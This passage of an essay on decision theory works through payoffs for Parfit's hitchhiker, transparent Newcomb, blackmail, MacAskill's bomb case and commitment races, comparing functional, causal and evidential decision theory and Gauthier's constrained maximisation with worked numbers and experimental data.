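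This answer works if the value of each act changes gradually. Let *b* again be the chance that the forecast would change along with the agent's output. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*b* − 1,000 more than taking both. The two acts are equally good when *b* is 0.001, which is where the advice switches, so a small error about that point makes little difference. But if a process either represents her algorithm or does not, and she knows exactly how it works, a small change in the process could take one-boxing from 1,000 worse than two-boxing to 979,000 better. MacAskill is right to find that implausible. An FDT agent can avoid the jump by treating dependence as a matter of degree, but the published theory does not say how to measure that degree.

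### Choosing one's predictor

The distinction matters to an agent who can choose her predictor. Suppose she does not know her nationality and must pick between the predictor who models her reasoning and the one who goes by nationality. An FDT agent expects 990,000 from the first and 501,000 from the second, so she would pay up to 489,000 for the first. A CDT agent who cannot precommit expects 11,000 from the first and 501,000 from the second, so she would pay up to 490,000 for the second.

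An FDT agent sometimes prefers the nationality predictor to the one who understands her. If she knows she is Scottish, she gets 1,001,000 from him, because he fills the box and she takes both. More generally, she prefers a prediction based on the label when it gives her more than a 98.9 per cent chance of a full box. Being modelled is valuable to her because she can then earn the million by how she decides, and she gains nothing from this if she would get the million anyway.

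A predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is an intermediate case. If a CDT agent expects to face the boxes many times, she has a causal reason to take one box early on, since this makes the predictor more likely to forecast that she will take one box later. On the last occasion she takes both. An FDT agent will take one box even on the last occasion if she thinks her earlier choices came from the same function she is running now, because if that function told her to take both boxes now, it would have done so earlier too and given her a worse record. It is less clear that the function is the same than it is with an exact copy, since she now remembers things she did not know then.

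## Parfit's hitchhiker and the value of being read accurately

Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker in Derek Parfit's example knows what the predictor expected of her when she chooses. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw 1,000 dollars there and give it to him. He cannot make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell whether people are lying with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing a million dollars. Once she is safely in the city, should she pay?

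### What each point of accuracy is worth

Suppose the driver reads an agent correctly with probability *q*, whether or not she would pay, and count dying in the desert as 0. An agent who would pay gets a ride with probability *q* and then ends up with 999,000, so her policy is worth 999,000*q*. An agent who would refuse gets a ride only if the driver misreads her, so her policy is worth 1,000,000(1 − *q*). Paying is the better policy when *q* is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

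| Driver's accuracy | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,500 | 500,000 |
| 75% | 749,250 | 250,000 |
| 90% | 899,100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 989,010 | 10,000 |

Each further percentage point of accuracy raises the expected payoff by 9,990 for an agent who pays and lowers it by 10,000 for one who does not. The payer's gain is slightly smaller than the non-payer's loss because she hands over 1,000 whenever the driver rescues her.

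A single figure for the driver's accuracy combines two skills, believing honest people and catching liars. The honest hitchhiker benefits directly only from the first. If the driver gets better only at catching liars, her chance of a lift stays the same. He could even catch every liar by refusing everyone. She may still benefit indirectly when he catches more liars, because a driver may stop offering lifts if passengers often cheat him.

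A lie detector also responds to what the hitchhiker expects to do, which may differ from what she will do. Suppose she predicts her own behaviour correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the driver reads her expectation correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, he predicts her behaviour correctly only 89.2 per cent of the time. With this driver, each percentage point of self-knowledge is worth about 9,790 to an agent who will pay. An agent who will refuse does better if she sincerely believes she will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this possibility by assuming the agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival.

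### Refusing in the city, and two full boxes

On arrival, a CDT agent sees that paying will cost her 1,000 and bring her nothing, so she refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that the driver brought her to the city. Paying would be no further evidence of a good outcome, and it would leave her 1,000 poorer. In the desert, neither agent can honestly say that she would pay, so the driver will probably leave her there.

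An FDT agent in the city still considers the scenarios in which the driver left without her. She asks what would follow if her decision function returned "refuse" on the input "I have arrived". In most such scenarios, the driver would have foreseen the refusal and left her behind, so she would never have received that input. Paying has an expected value of 989,010 and refusing has one of 10,000, so she pays even though she can see that she is already safe.

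Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case is equivalent to Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in box B only if he expects the agent to leave the 1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees two full boxes gets 1,000,000 if she leaves box A and 1,001,000 if she takes it. If box B is empty, she takes the 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 from each amount gives 999,000, 1,000,000 and 0, which are the hitchhiker's payoffs for paying, refusing and dying. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the policy of leaving box A has an expected payoff of 990,010, and the policy of taking it 11,000.

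The threshold is therefore 0.50025, the same as the hitchhiker's, whereas it was 0.5005 for opaque boxes. An agent who takes only the opaque box gives up the 1,000 whether or not the million is there. With transparent boxes, she gives it up only when she sees the million, which happens about half the time when the predictor's accuracy is close to one half.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think it is rational to take both transparent boxes, but many also think the hitchhiker should pay. They suggest that the difference comes from presentation. One story draws attention to the money in the second box and the other to death in the desert, where refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust. This seems right, but it doesn't favour either choice. A causal decision theorist can agree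 that the two problems are equivalent and argue that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay, and that we are reluctant to say so for moral reasons.

The transparent boxes cause more trouble for EDT than for CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside them, but an EDT agent takes one box if she can't see inside and both if she can. If the EDT agent could wear a blindfold, and the predictor knew that she would, her expected payoff would rise from 11,000 to 990,000. She would therefore pay up to 979,000 for the blindfold, whereas an FDT agent would gain nothing from it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for receiving information.

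### Who would buy accuracy beforehand?

Suppose the agent can choose between two roads before setting out. Drivers on one road predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether she will pay them, and drivers on the other with 99 per cent accuracy. An FDT agent would pay up to 89,910 to take the road with the more accurate drivers. A CDT agent who knows she will refuse to pay the driver on arrival would pay up to 90,000 to take the road with the less accurate ones.

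Choosing a road has ordinary effects, so it requires no special decision theory. The two agents disagree about the roads because they expect to act differently in the city. A CDT agent can change what she will do there if she can buy a way to bind herself, such as an irrevocable instruction to her bank to pay any driver who rescues her. With a 99 per cent accurate driver, the instruction would raise her expected payoff from 10,000 to 989,010. Once she has given it, each percentage point of the driver's accuracy raises her expected payoff as much as it raises an FDT agent's.

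A CDT agent benefits from an accurate driver and a binding commitment to pay only if she has both. Suppose the only driver she can expect decides by tossing a coin. Replacing him with a 99 per cent accurate driver would lower her expected payoff by 490,000 if she remained free to refuse to pay. Binding herself to pay while keeping the coin-tosser would lower it by 500. Doing both would raise it by 489,010.

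An FDT agent gains the same 489,010 from the better driver alone, because she will pay without any instruction to the bank. FDT saves her the price of a separate binding device, and it also helps if she first thinks about the problem when the driver is already studying her face and she has no time to visit a bank. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist rejects that step, because only the early commitment helps cause the rescue.

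### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier had defended a similar view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep agreements. As Mintoff sets out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only when doing so is best for her. A constrained maximiser cooperates if, given how likely others are to cooperate, she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. She defects against people she expects to defect.

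If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser does equally badly with straightforward maximisers but cooperates with other constrained maximisers, so she does better overall if there is any chance of meeting one of them. Real people are not transparent, so Gauthier gave a second argument for people who are "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

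The second argument depends on three probabilities. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *e* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, who then exploits her. Suppose a lone defector gets 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The average payoffs are then:

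Constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*e*/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2*re*/3

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones when *p*/*e* is above 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. Mutual recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation if the population is evenly divided, and more than eleven times as likely if only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser. With an even split, a *p* of 0.6 and an *e* of 0.1, a constrained maximiser averages a payoff of 0.417 and a straightforward one 0.367.

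In an earlier essay Gauthier had argued more simply that a constrained maximiser, unlike a straightforward one, has some chance of making and keeping an agreement. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that the constrained maximiser's gains must also outweigh its losses from occasional exploitation. It adds that players must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and that how well each can do so must be common knowledge.

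Gauthier concluded that constrained maximisers have reason to become better at detecting other people's dispositions. According to the formula, raising *p* by 0.1 in an evenly divided population benefits a constrained maximiser as much as lowering *e* by 0.1. If nine people in ten are constrained, raising *p* benefits her nine times as much as lowering *e* by the same amount. But *p* depends on both partners recognising each other, so she must be able to read others as well as be readable, whereas the hitchhiker only needs to be readable.

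Mintoff describes a gap in the argument even for transparent people. Suppose two constrained maximisers each cooperate if and only if they expect the other to. Each can see this about the other and still not know what to expect, so both may fail to cooperate. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers would close the gap, but it is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested testing instead whether a person would return cooperation if she moved second and had seen her partner cooperate. The hitchhiker faces this test in the city, so one could define a constrained maximiser as someone who would pay the driver and who cooperates with others who would pay him.

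Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If two rational people choose their dispositions while each takes account of the other's choice, Franssen argues, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. With the payoffs above, if one person chooses constraint, the other should too, provided *p* is more than twice *e*. If one chooses to be straightforward, the other should do the same whenever there is any risk of exploitation. So they could both settle on constraint or both settle on being straightforward, and they can't tell from the payoffs which to expect. FDT would not help two strangers who merely have the same options, but it would help two people who knew that they were running the same procedure, since they could then compare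 only outcomes in which they choose alike.

### A useful disposition and a rational act

Parfit accepted that it can be in a person's interests to be trustworthy, but he rejected Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he replies that it could be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

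Parfit's example comes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now pointless and prepares to leave. Under the drug's influence, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is also rational, because the act comes from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, particularly since seeing the man take the drug had already convinced the robber, and burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

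Gauthier revised his principle once, in response to an example of Parfit's about a threat (the next section covers threats). Parfit compares the original version, the revised one and a third that Gauthier could adopt instead. They give the hitchhiker different advice:

- If it is enough that she had good reason to acquire the disposition, she should pay.
- If she must also still believe that acquiring it made her life go better, she should pay, because it saved her life.
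- If having the disposition must be in her interests at the time she acts, she should refuse, because in the city it only costs her money.

Parfit argues that Gauthier must give up the second version too, since a past benefit is a poor reason to accept a present loss. But the third version permits people to break any promise that they can profitably break quickly and in secret. MacIntosh (1989) argues similarly in *Two Gauthiers?* that a person's reasons for becoming constrained also give her reason to stop, if she can, once her partner has cooperated. Other people will trust only a permanent disposition, so she has good reason to want hers to be permanent when she adopts it, but this does not make her later acts rational. MacIntosh describes this as having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

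MacIntosh prefers to treat the disposition as a change in what a person wants. A hitchhiker who has come to value keeping her word at more than 1,000 dollars will pay under CDT without any constraint. Schwarz similarly proposes a CDT agent who cares about her twin. Both proposals have the same drawback, because an agent whose preferences have changed is no longer playing the original game.

Schelling's example is a weaker objection to FDT than to Gauthier's view. An FDT agent judges an act by what depends on the output of her decision function, not by whether the act came from a useful disposition. The robber's decision depended on the drug and not on any forecast that the man would burn his manuscripts, so FDT gives the man no reason to burn them, if he can still follow a decision theory at all. The driver's decision does depend on a forecast of whether the hitchhiker will pay. Parfit's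 general point is still an objection to FDT, because a causal decision theorist can say that the hitchhiker's readiness to pay got her to the city and that paying now adds nothing.

Parfit and Gauthier agree that she should become the kind of person who pays. Parfit writes that they differ only over whether she acts rationally when she pays. They may also differ in practice, because Gauthier argued, in discussing nuclear deterrence, that people could not form an intention they thought it would be irrational to carry out. Parfit grants that this might sometimes be true, and that such people might need drugs or hypnosis to acquire a useful disposition. Believing Gauthier's theory would then be in their interests, because it would spare them those methods, but that would not make the theory true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and conceded that the beliefs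 would still be false. This also counts against relying too heavily on the greater wealth of FDT agents as evidence for FDT.

### How well people read one another

Parfit notes that it would be better still to seem trustworthy without being so. Gauthier at first answered that people are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up the claim, but Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument needs it. Experiments can test how well people read one another.

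Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published a well-known experiment in 1993. They put students who were strangers in groups of three. The students talked for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. Mutual cooperation paid each player 2 dollars and mutual defection 1 dollar, while a lone defector got 3 dollars and a lone cooperator nothing. Each student also predicted what the other two would do. Anyone planning to defect had a reason to appear cooperative during the conversation, yet the students' predictions were better than chance.

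*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined this experiment with two earlier replications and three new studies, for a total of about 700 participants. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), so the odds of a player predicting cooperation were about twice as high when the partner was going to cooperate. The results varied a good deal. One of the new studies found no sign of accuracy, and another, in which players learned each other's decisions afterwards, found an odds ratio of 4. The researchers left out people who openly promised to defect, whose partners always predicted correctly. Players tended to expect too much cooperation.

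Suppose people predict cooperation from 80 per cent of those who will cooperate. An odds ratio of 2.19 then implies that they also predict it from about 65 per cent of those who will defect. If the driver reads people this well, a hitchhiker who would pay can expect 799,200 and one who would refuse can expect about 650,000. Paying is therefore the better policy even if the driver is no better a judge than these students.

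Gauthier's condition is much harder to meet. If two constrained maximisers recognise each other independently, each with probability 0.8, then *p* is 0.64, while *e* is about 0.65. So *p*/*e* is about 1, but with the payoffs above it has to exceed 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained. With this odds ratio, *p*/*e* never rises above about 1.01, whatever the probability of recognition. The condition is easier to meet if cooperation brings large gains and exploiting a cooperator adds little to them. People may also judge friends and colleagues better than strangers they met ten to thirty minutes ago, though the studies included too few acquaintances to settle this.

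People's accuracy isn't fixed either, because swindlers can improve too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports Frank's argument that natural selection will favour more effort in scrutinising others as cheats do more harm. By the same logic, selection should favour more effort in manipulation when successful cheating brings larger gains. The two abilities might keep pace, or one might pull ahead. Scrutiny also has drawbacks, which a later section discusses.

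### Cooperating because others might notice

People often cooperate in anonymous one-shot games, where nobody can read them. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, suggest that people carry over a belief from everyday life that others may detect a change of strategy and respond to it. Translucent players differ from those of standard game theory in having this belief.

In their model of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player a benefit *B*. A player who intends to cooperate believes that her partner will cooperate with probability *β*. She also believes that if she decides to defect instead, her partner will notice with probability *α* and defect too. Cooperating is worth *βB* − *c* to her, and defecting is worth (1 − *α*)*βB*. She should therefore cooperate if and only if

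*αβB* > *c*

Suppose the benefit is ten times the cost and she thinks her partner 60 per cent likely to cooperate. She should cooperate if she puts the chance of detection above one in six. If the benefit is only twice the cost, the chance has to be above five in six.

This has the same form as the rule for similar partners, with *αβ* as the chance that the partner's choice would change along with hers. But here her switching would cause the partner's choice to change, for example through a guilty expression, so a causal decision theorist can accept the reasoning without a shared algorithm or a special view of what her choice controls.

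The model fits experimental findings that people cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller, and contribute more to public goods in larger groups. As evidence that people feel translucent, Capraro and Halpern cite research in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous or less likely to drop litter. However, they had no measurement of *α* and acknowledge that a model in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off predicts the same patterns in these games. They expect that several factors contribute to cooperation.

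Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 63 per cent of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice, and about 90 per cent defected when they did. Capraro and Halpern explain that once a player knows the other's choice, detection can no longer change it, so translucency gives her no reason to cooperate. The hitchhiker is in that position when she reaches the city, because the driver has already made his choice. A selfish CDT agent who believes that her face reveals her intentions has a reason to want to be trustworthy while she is in the desert, but no reason to pay once she arrives in the city.

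## Blackmail, the bomb, and predictors who threaten or err

The driver in Parfit's example helps people he expects to pay, whereas a blackmailer threatens them, so an agent facing a blackmailer gains if he can see that she would refuse. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call the mechanical blackmail, a man holds information that would cost him and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program himself. He does not want to ruin himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay when she receives his letter. The agent has now received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

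### Refusing with the letter in hand

CDT and EDT agents pay, because the program is already running and losing 1,000 is better than losing a million. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he has a reason to threaten them. If he never makes mistakes, either agent would pay up to 1,000 beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

An FDT agent asks what would follow from each output of her decision function on the input "the letter has arrived". If the output were "pay", the blackmailer would have foreseen it and started the program, and she would lose 1,000. If it were "refuse", he would have foreseen that and left the program alone. So she refuses. She loses nothing by this policy against a perfect predictor, because he never sends her the letter.

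A fallible blackmailer will sometimes threaten a person who would refuse. Let *e* be the chance that he makes this mistake, and assume, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that he always threatens a person who would pay. Refusing then costs 1,000,000*e* on average, and paying costs 1,000.

| Chance that he misreads a refuser | Average loss if she would refuse | Average loss if she would pay | Benefit of refusing |
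|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.09% | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.11% | 1,100 | 1,000 | −100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | −9,000 |

FDT advises the agent to refuse if the blackmailer misreads fewer than 0.1 per cent of refusers, and to pay if he misreads more. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she should pay if the rate is 0.011 per cent, but refusing would then cost her only 110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11.) The driver needed much less accuracy, only slightly better than a coin toss, for paying to be the better policy. This is because the hitchhiker gives up 1,000 for a rescue worth a million, while the refuser risks a million to save 1,000. In general, refusing is better when the error rate *e* is below the demand divided by the harm. If the blackmailer demanded 100,000, she should refuse even if he misread 9 per cent of refusers.

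An FDT agent does not gain from every improvement in the blackmailer's accuracy. If he misreads 1 per cent of refusers, or even half a per cent, she pays and loses 1,000. She starts to gain once the rate falls below 0.1 per cent. A CDT agent who cannot bind herself will pay however accurate he is, so she benefits only if he mistakes her for a refuser.

This blackmailer gains 1,000 if she pays and loses a million if she doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure she will pay. A blackmailer who loses nothing if refused could threaten people on weak evidence that they would pay, and an FDT agent would often do better to pay him.

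### The one-dollar demand

Suppose that exposure of an indiscretion would ruin the agent, and the blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of 1 dollar. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that of course she should pay. Someone who refuses would probably not have been threatened, but she has been, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." To rule out easy replies, he stipulates that the blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, so an FDT agent can end up in this position. He also stipulates that she is certain nothing similar will happen to her again, so refusing cannot deter anyone.

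FDT tells the victim to refuse only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. If ruin is as bad as losing a million dollars, he has to misread fewer than one refuser in a million. FDT and CDT therefore both tell her to pay the dollar to any ordinary blackmailer. When he is that accurate, a defender of FDT can do little more than restate the theory. Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his own judgement from neutral premises either.

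If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, Schwarz also points out, FDT has the odd feature of judging a refusal entirely by scenarios in which the agent does not refuse. When she supposes that her function returns "refuse", she imagines a world in which no letter arrives, so she has nothing to refuse. This is consistent, because FDT evaluates the function's outputs rather than acts. But it adds to Schwarz's doubt that Joyce's theorem about preferences and expected utility extends to FDT, because the theorem assumes that supposing an act includes supposing that one performs it.

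Schwarz thinks that a strong sense of pride would protect an agent just as well. A CDT agent who would rather see both herself and the blackmailer harmed than submit will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. In the mechanical case, she would have to mind submitting as much as losing 999,000 dollars. Unlike an FDT agent, she would also refuse a blackmailer who often misreads people, and one who threatens everybody.

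Parfit used a similar threat to argue against Gauthier's view that useful dispositions make acts rational. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb, so the other protects himself by making himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational. On his revised view, it is rational for the man to give way if the disposition has done him more harm than good. Parfit replied that the disposition might already have saved the man's life, in which case the revised view still requires him to ignore the threat and die, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach.

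FDT does not have to give that advice. The agent can ask what depends on her response to this particular demand, without defending a general habit of ignoring threats. If she would give up a coconut when rescue was near, her neighbour might exploit this and take one, but if she would refuse, she dies whenever he has a lapse. The coconut is worth so little that refusing is the better policy only if lapses are extraordinarily rare.

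### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case, first presented in Soares and Fallenstein's paper, that looks like blackmail but contains no threat. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him 1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

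An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she has them. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does not affect the termites. On FDT, her answer determines only whether she gets the letter. If the chance of termites is 10 per cent, then on average an agent who would pay loses 100,900 and one who would refuse loses 100,000.

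The predictor can therefore make money from an EDT agent, but not from an FDT agent, by modelling her accurately and arranging for her to receive good news.

### The bomb

An FDT agent who refuses a mistaken blackmailer loses a million dollars. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which such a mistake is far more harmful. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see what she would choose. He put the bomb in Left if he predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, he explains that he predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody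 will ever predict her behaviour again.

CDT and EDT recommend taking Right, while FDT recommends Left. If her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and she would have found an empty box and kept her 100 dollars. If death is as bad as losing a million dollars, a policy of taking Left loses her far less than a trillionth of a cent on average, and FDT would recommend Left as long as the predictor made fewer than one mistake in 10,000. If she valued her life more highly, the predictor would have to be more accurate, but MacAskill's predictor is accurate enough for any value below about 10²⁶ dollars.

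MacAskill thinks this violates one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would give her, she should choose the act that gives the most, and she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to do so. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

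FDT violates this principle in milder cases too. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows that paying will only cost her money, and an agent who sees two full boxes knows she could take both. So anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs. But the hitchhiker is alive because she is a person who pays, while the agent who takes Left gets nothing in return, because all the benefits of her policy lie in scenarios that did not happen. She is also the rare FDT agent who ends up worse off than a CDT agent would in her place, so the claim that "FDT agents get rich" does not hold in her case.

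### What did the simulation see?

Wei Dai noticed that the case is ambiguous, because the simulated agent may have seen an empty Left box. She would then have taken Left, since it was free, and the predictor should have forecast Left. If the real agent nevertheless sees a bomb, the predictor has made a mistake, and nothing she does on seeing the bomb could have influenced his forecast. In that case FDT recommends Right, like the other theories.

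The objection works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. The real agent may then be unable to tell whether she is the simulation. If she is disposed to take Left, almost every agent of her kind who sees a bomb is a simulation, because the predictor hardly ever puts a real bomb in front of her. Dai considers an agent who cares only about what happens to *her*, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses. If she is real, taking Left kills her. So she should take Right.

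An agent who follows Dai's theory, UDT, cannot give this answer, because her utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking one person in them as "me". She therefore has to care about her copies. Dai thinks this version of the objection may succeed for humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way, but he sees no need to build an AI that is. A reader replied that even a selfish person would commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment, and he was not sure how to reply to that.

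### Value before the prediction

Demski does not find FDT's advice bizarre, because he judges a policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. By this standard, an agent who takes Left does better in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He compares the agent in that one case to a gambler who takes a bet at those odds and loses. The gambler can regret the outcome, but the bet was still good.

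MacAskill objects that this standard has absurd implications in other cases. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. Avocado is better by her earlier probabilities, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that his standard applies to policies. "Eat whichever turns out to taste better" has a higher expected value beforehand than "eat avocado whatever happens", so the agent should choose hummus after the tasting. The best policy requires a choice that looks bad after the observation only in problems like the bomb, where what the agent sees depends on a forecast of her response.

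That answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with the gambler is weak because the gambler can't take back the bet, while the agent in front of the boxes can still pay 100 dollars to take Right and live. Demski's case therefore also depends on the principle that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers fare in the whole process. An engineer designing an agent has good reason to think this way, but it is less clear why someone who already knows the outcome should. MacAskill doubts that what happens in other possible worlds is a compelling measure at all.

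### Commitment in place of rational choice

MacAskill suggests that CDT can keep much of what is attractive in FDT if we apply it to more than acts. Under what he calls global CDT, the right kind of person to be is one who refuses blackmailers, but paying is the right act once the threat has arrived. This is close to Parfit's answer to Gauthier.

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, makes a similar proposal but keeps FDT's advice about what to do. Everybody agrees that an agent who can bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer should do so. Schmied suggests that she make one general commitment now, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. She would then refuse blackmailers, pay the driver and take the box with the bomb, as an FDT agent would, but she could call some of these acts irrational.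 Schmied distinguishes commitment theory, which studies how we should make our future selves choose irrationally, from decision theory, which studies which choices are rational.

The proposal makes taking Left easier to understand. In Schmied's retelling, the agent weeps, reaches for the safe box and finds that she cannot betray her past self. But accepting the proposal means giving up the claim that made FDT controversial, that taking Left is the rational choice, and some of the theory's supporters will not want to do that. Schmied prefers a different framing and offers this one to bridge the disagreement. He regards it as an empirical question whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives were at stake.

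A CDT agent also has no reason to make the commitment as broad as FDT requires. A commitment she makes today can influence tomorrow's predictions, but not a blackmailer who finished studying her last year. An FDT agent would refuse him anyway. Schmied thinks this difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody has been modelling our earlier selves closely enough to detect it. But the date of the commitment matters a great deal in the bomb case, because the predictor died long ago.

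### When a predictor cannot be deterred

Some predictors harm an agent whatever she would do. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt an old story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. In their version, Death perfectly predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and meets her there. She values survival at 1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1,000. An FDT agent stays, because she will die in either city and staying saves the fare. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city she expects to be in, she has reason to choose the other.

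If someone offers the agent a random coin that even Death cannot predict, she can let it choose the city and have an even chance of surviving. The coin is therefore worth $499,500 to an FDT agent, after allowing for the fare. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent would not pay a dollar for it, because she treats Death's location as independent of hers and so already acts as if she had at least an even chance. An FDT agent would pay heavily to stop Death from predicting her accurately, even if she wanted the driver to do so.

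A blackmailer can also make himself impossible to deter by threatening people whatever he predicts they will do. Refusing then no longer lowers the chance of a threat, so an FDT agent pays 1,000 rather than lose a million. This policy is risky for a blackmailer who also loses a million whenever a victim refuses. If a share *s* of his victims refuse, he gains 1,000(1 − *s*) and loses 1,000,000*s* on average, so he profits only if fewer than about one victim in 1,000 refuses. A few people who always refuse would therefore protect everyone from a blackmailer who can't tell them apart from the rest. If he learns to recognise them, he can threaten only the others.

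The blackmailer might also have resolved to ignore predictions only because he expected FDT agents to give in to blackmailers who ignore them. His resolution would then depend on the agents' policy, and they should refuse him. If he foresees this, he may try to make his resolution independent of their response. The published theory takes the graph of dependences as given, so it cannot determine whether the blackmailer or the agents commit first.

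### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each. Suppose one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window while the other is watching. The other driver's best response is to swerve, which gives her −1.

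Once the wheel is gone, she is better off having seen him throw it away, because she might otherwise have driven into him. But his knowing that she would see it leaves her worse off, since he would have had nothing to gain from throwing it away if he had known she was blindfolded. In the symmetric equilibrium of the ordinary game, each driver keeps going one time in ten and gets −0.1 on average, so the blindfold could be worth 0.9 to her. An FDT agent doesn't need a blindfold if her rival throws out the wheel only when he predicts that she will swerve, since she can refuse to swerve. She does need one against a rival who would throw it out however she would respond, but would hold back if he saw that she couldn't watch.

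Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts will want to commit as early as possible. Such agents are bullies, because they make a threat whenever they expect it to work, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat, even one made to exploit them. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other.

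Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when she commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent who works out by reasoning alone that her rival will not back down is in the same position as a driver who sees her opponent throw out the steering wheel. Further thought can therefore weaken her position, so she has an incentive to commit before thinking things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. Each counts any demand above its standard of fair division as bullying, but their standards differ slightly. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully and they go to war.

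In chicken, a mistaken belief about a rival is enough to cause a crash. Suppose each driver is 95 per cent sure that the other will back down when faced with a firm commitment, and expects −1 if she waits. Each then expects 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, from committing, so both commit and get −10.

### Proposed remedies

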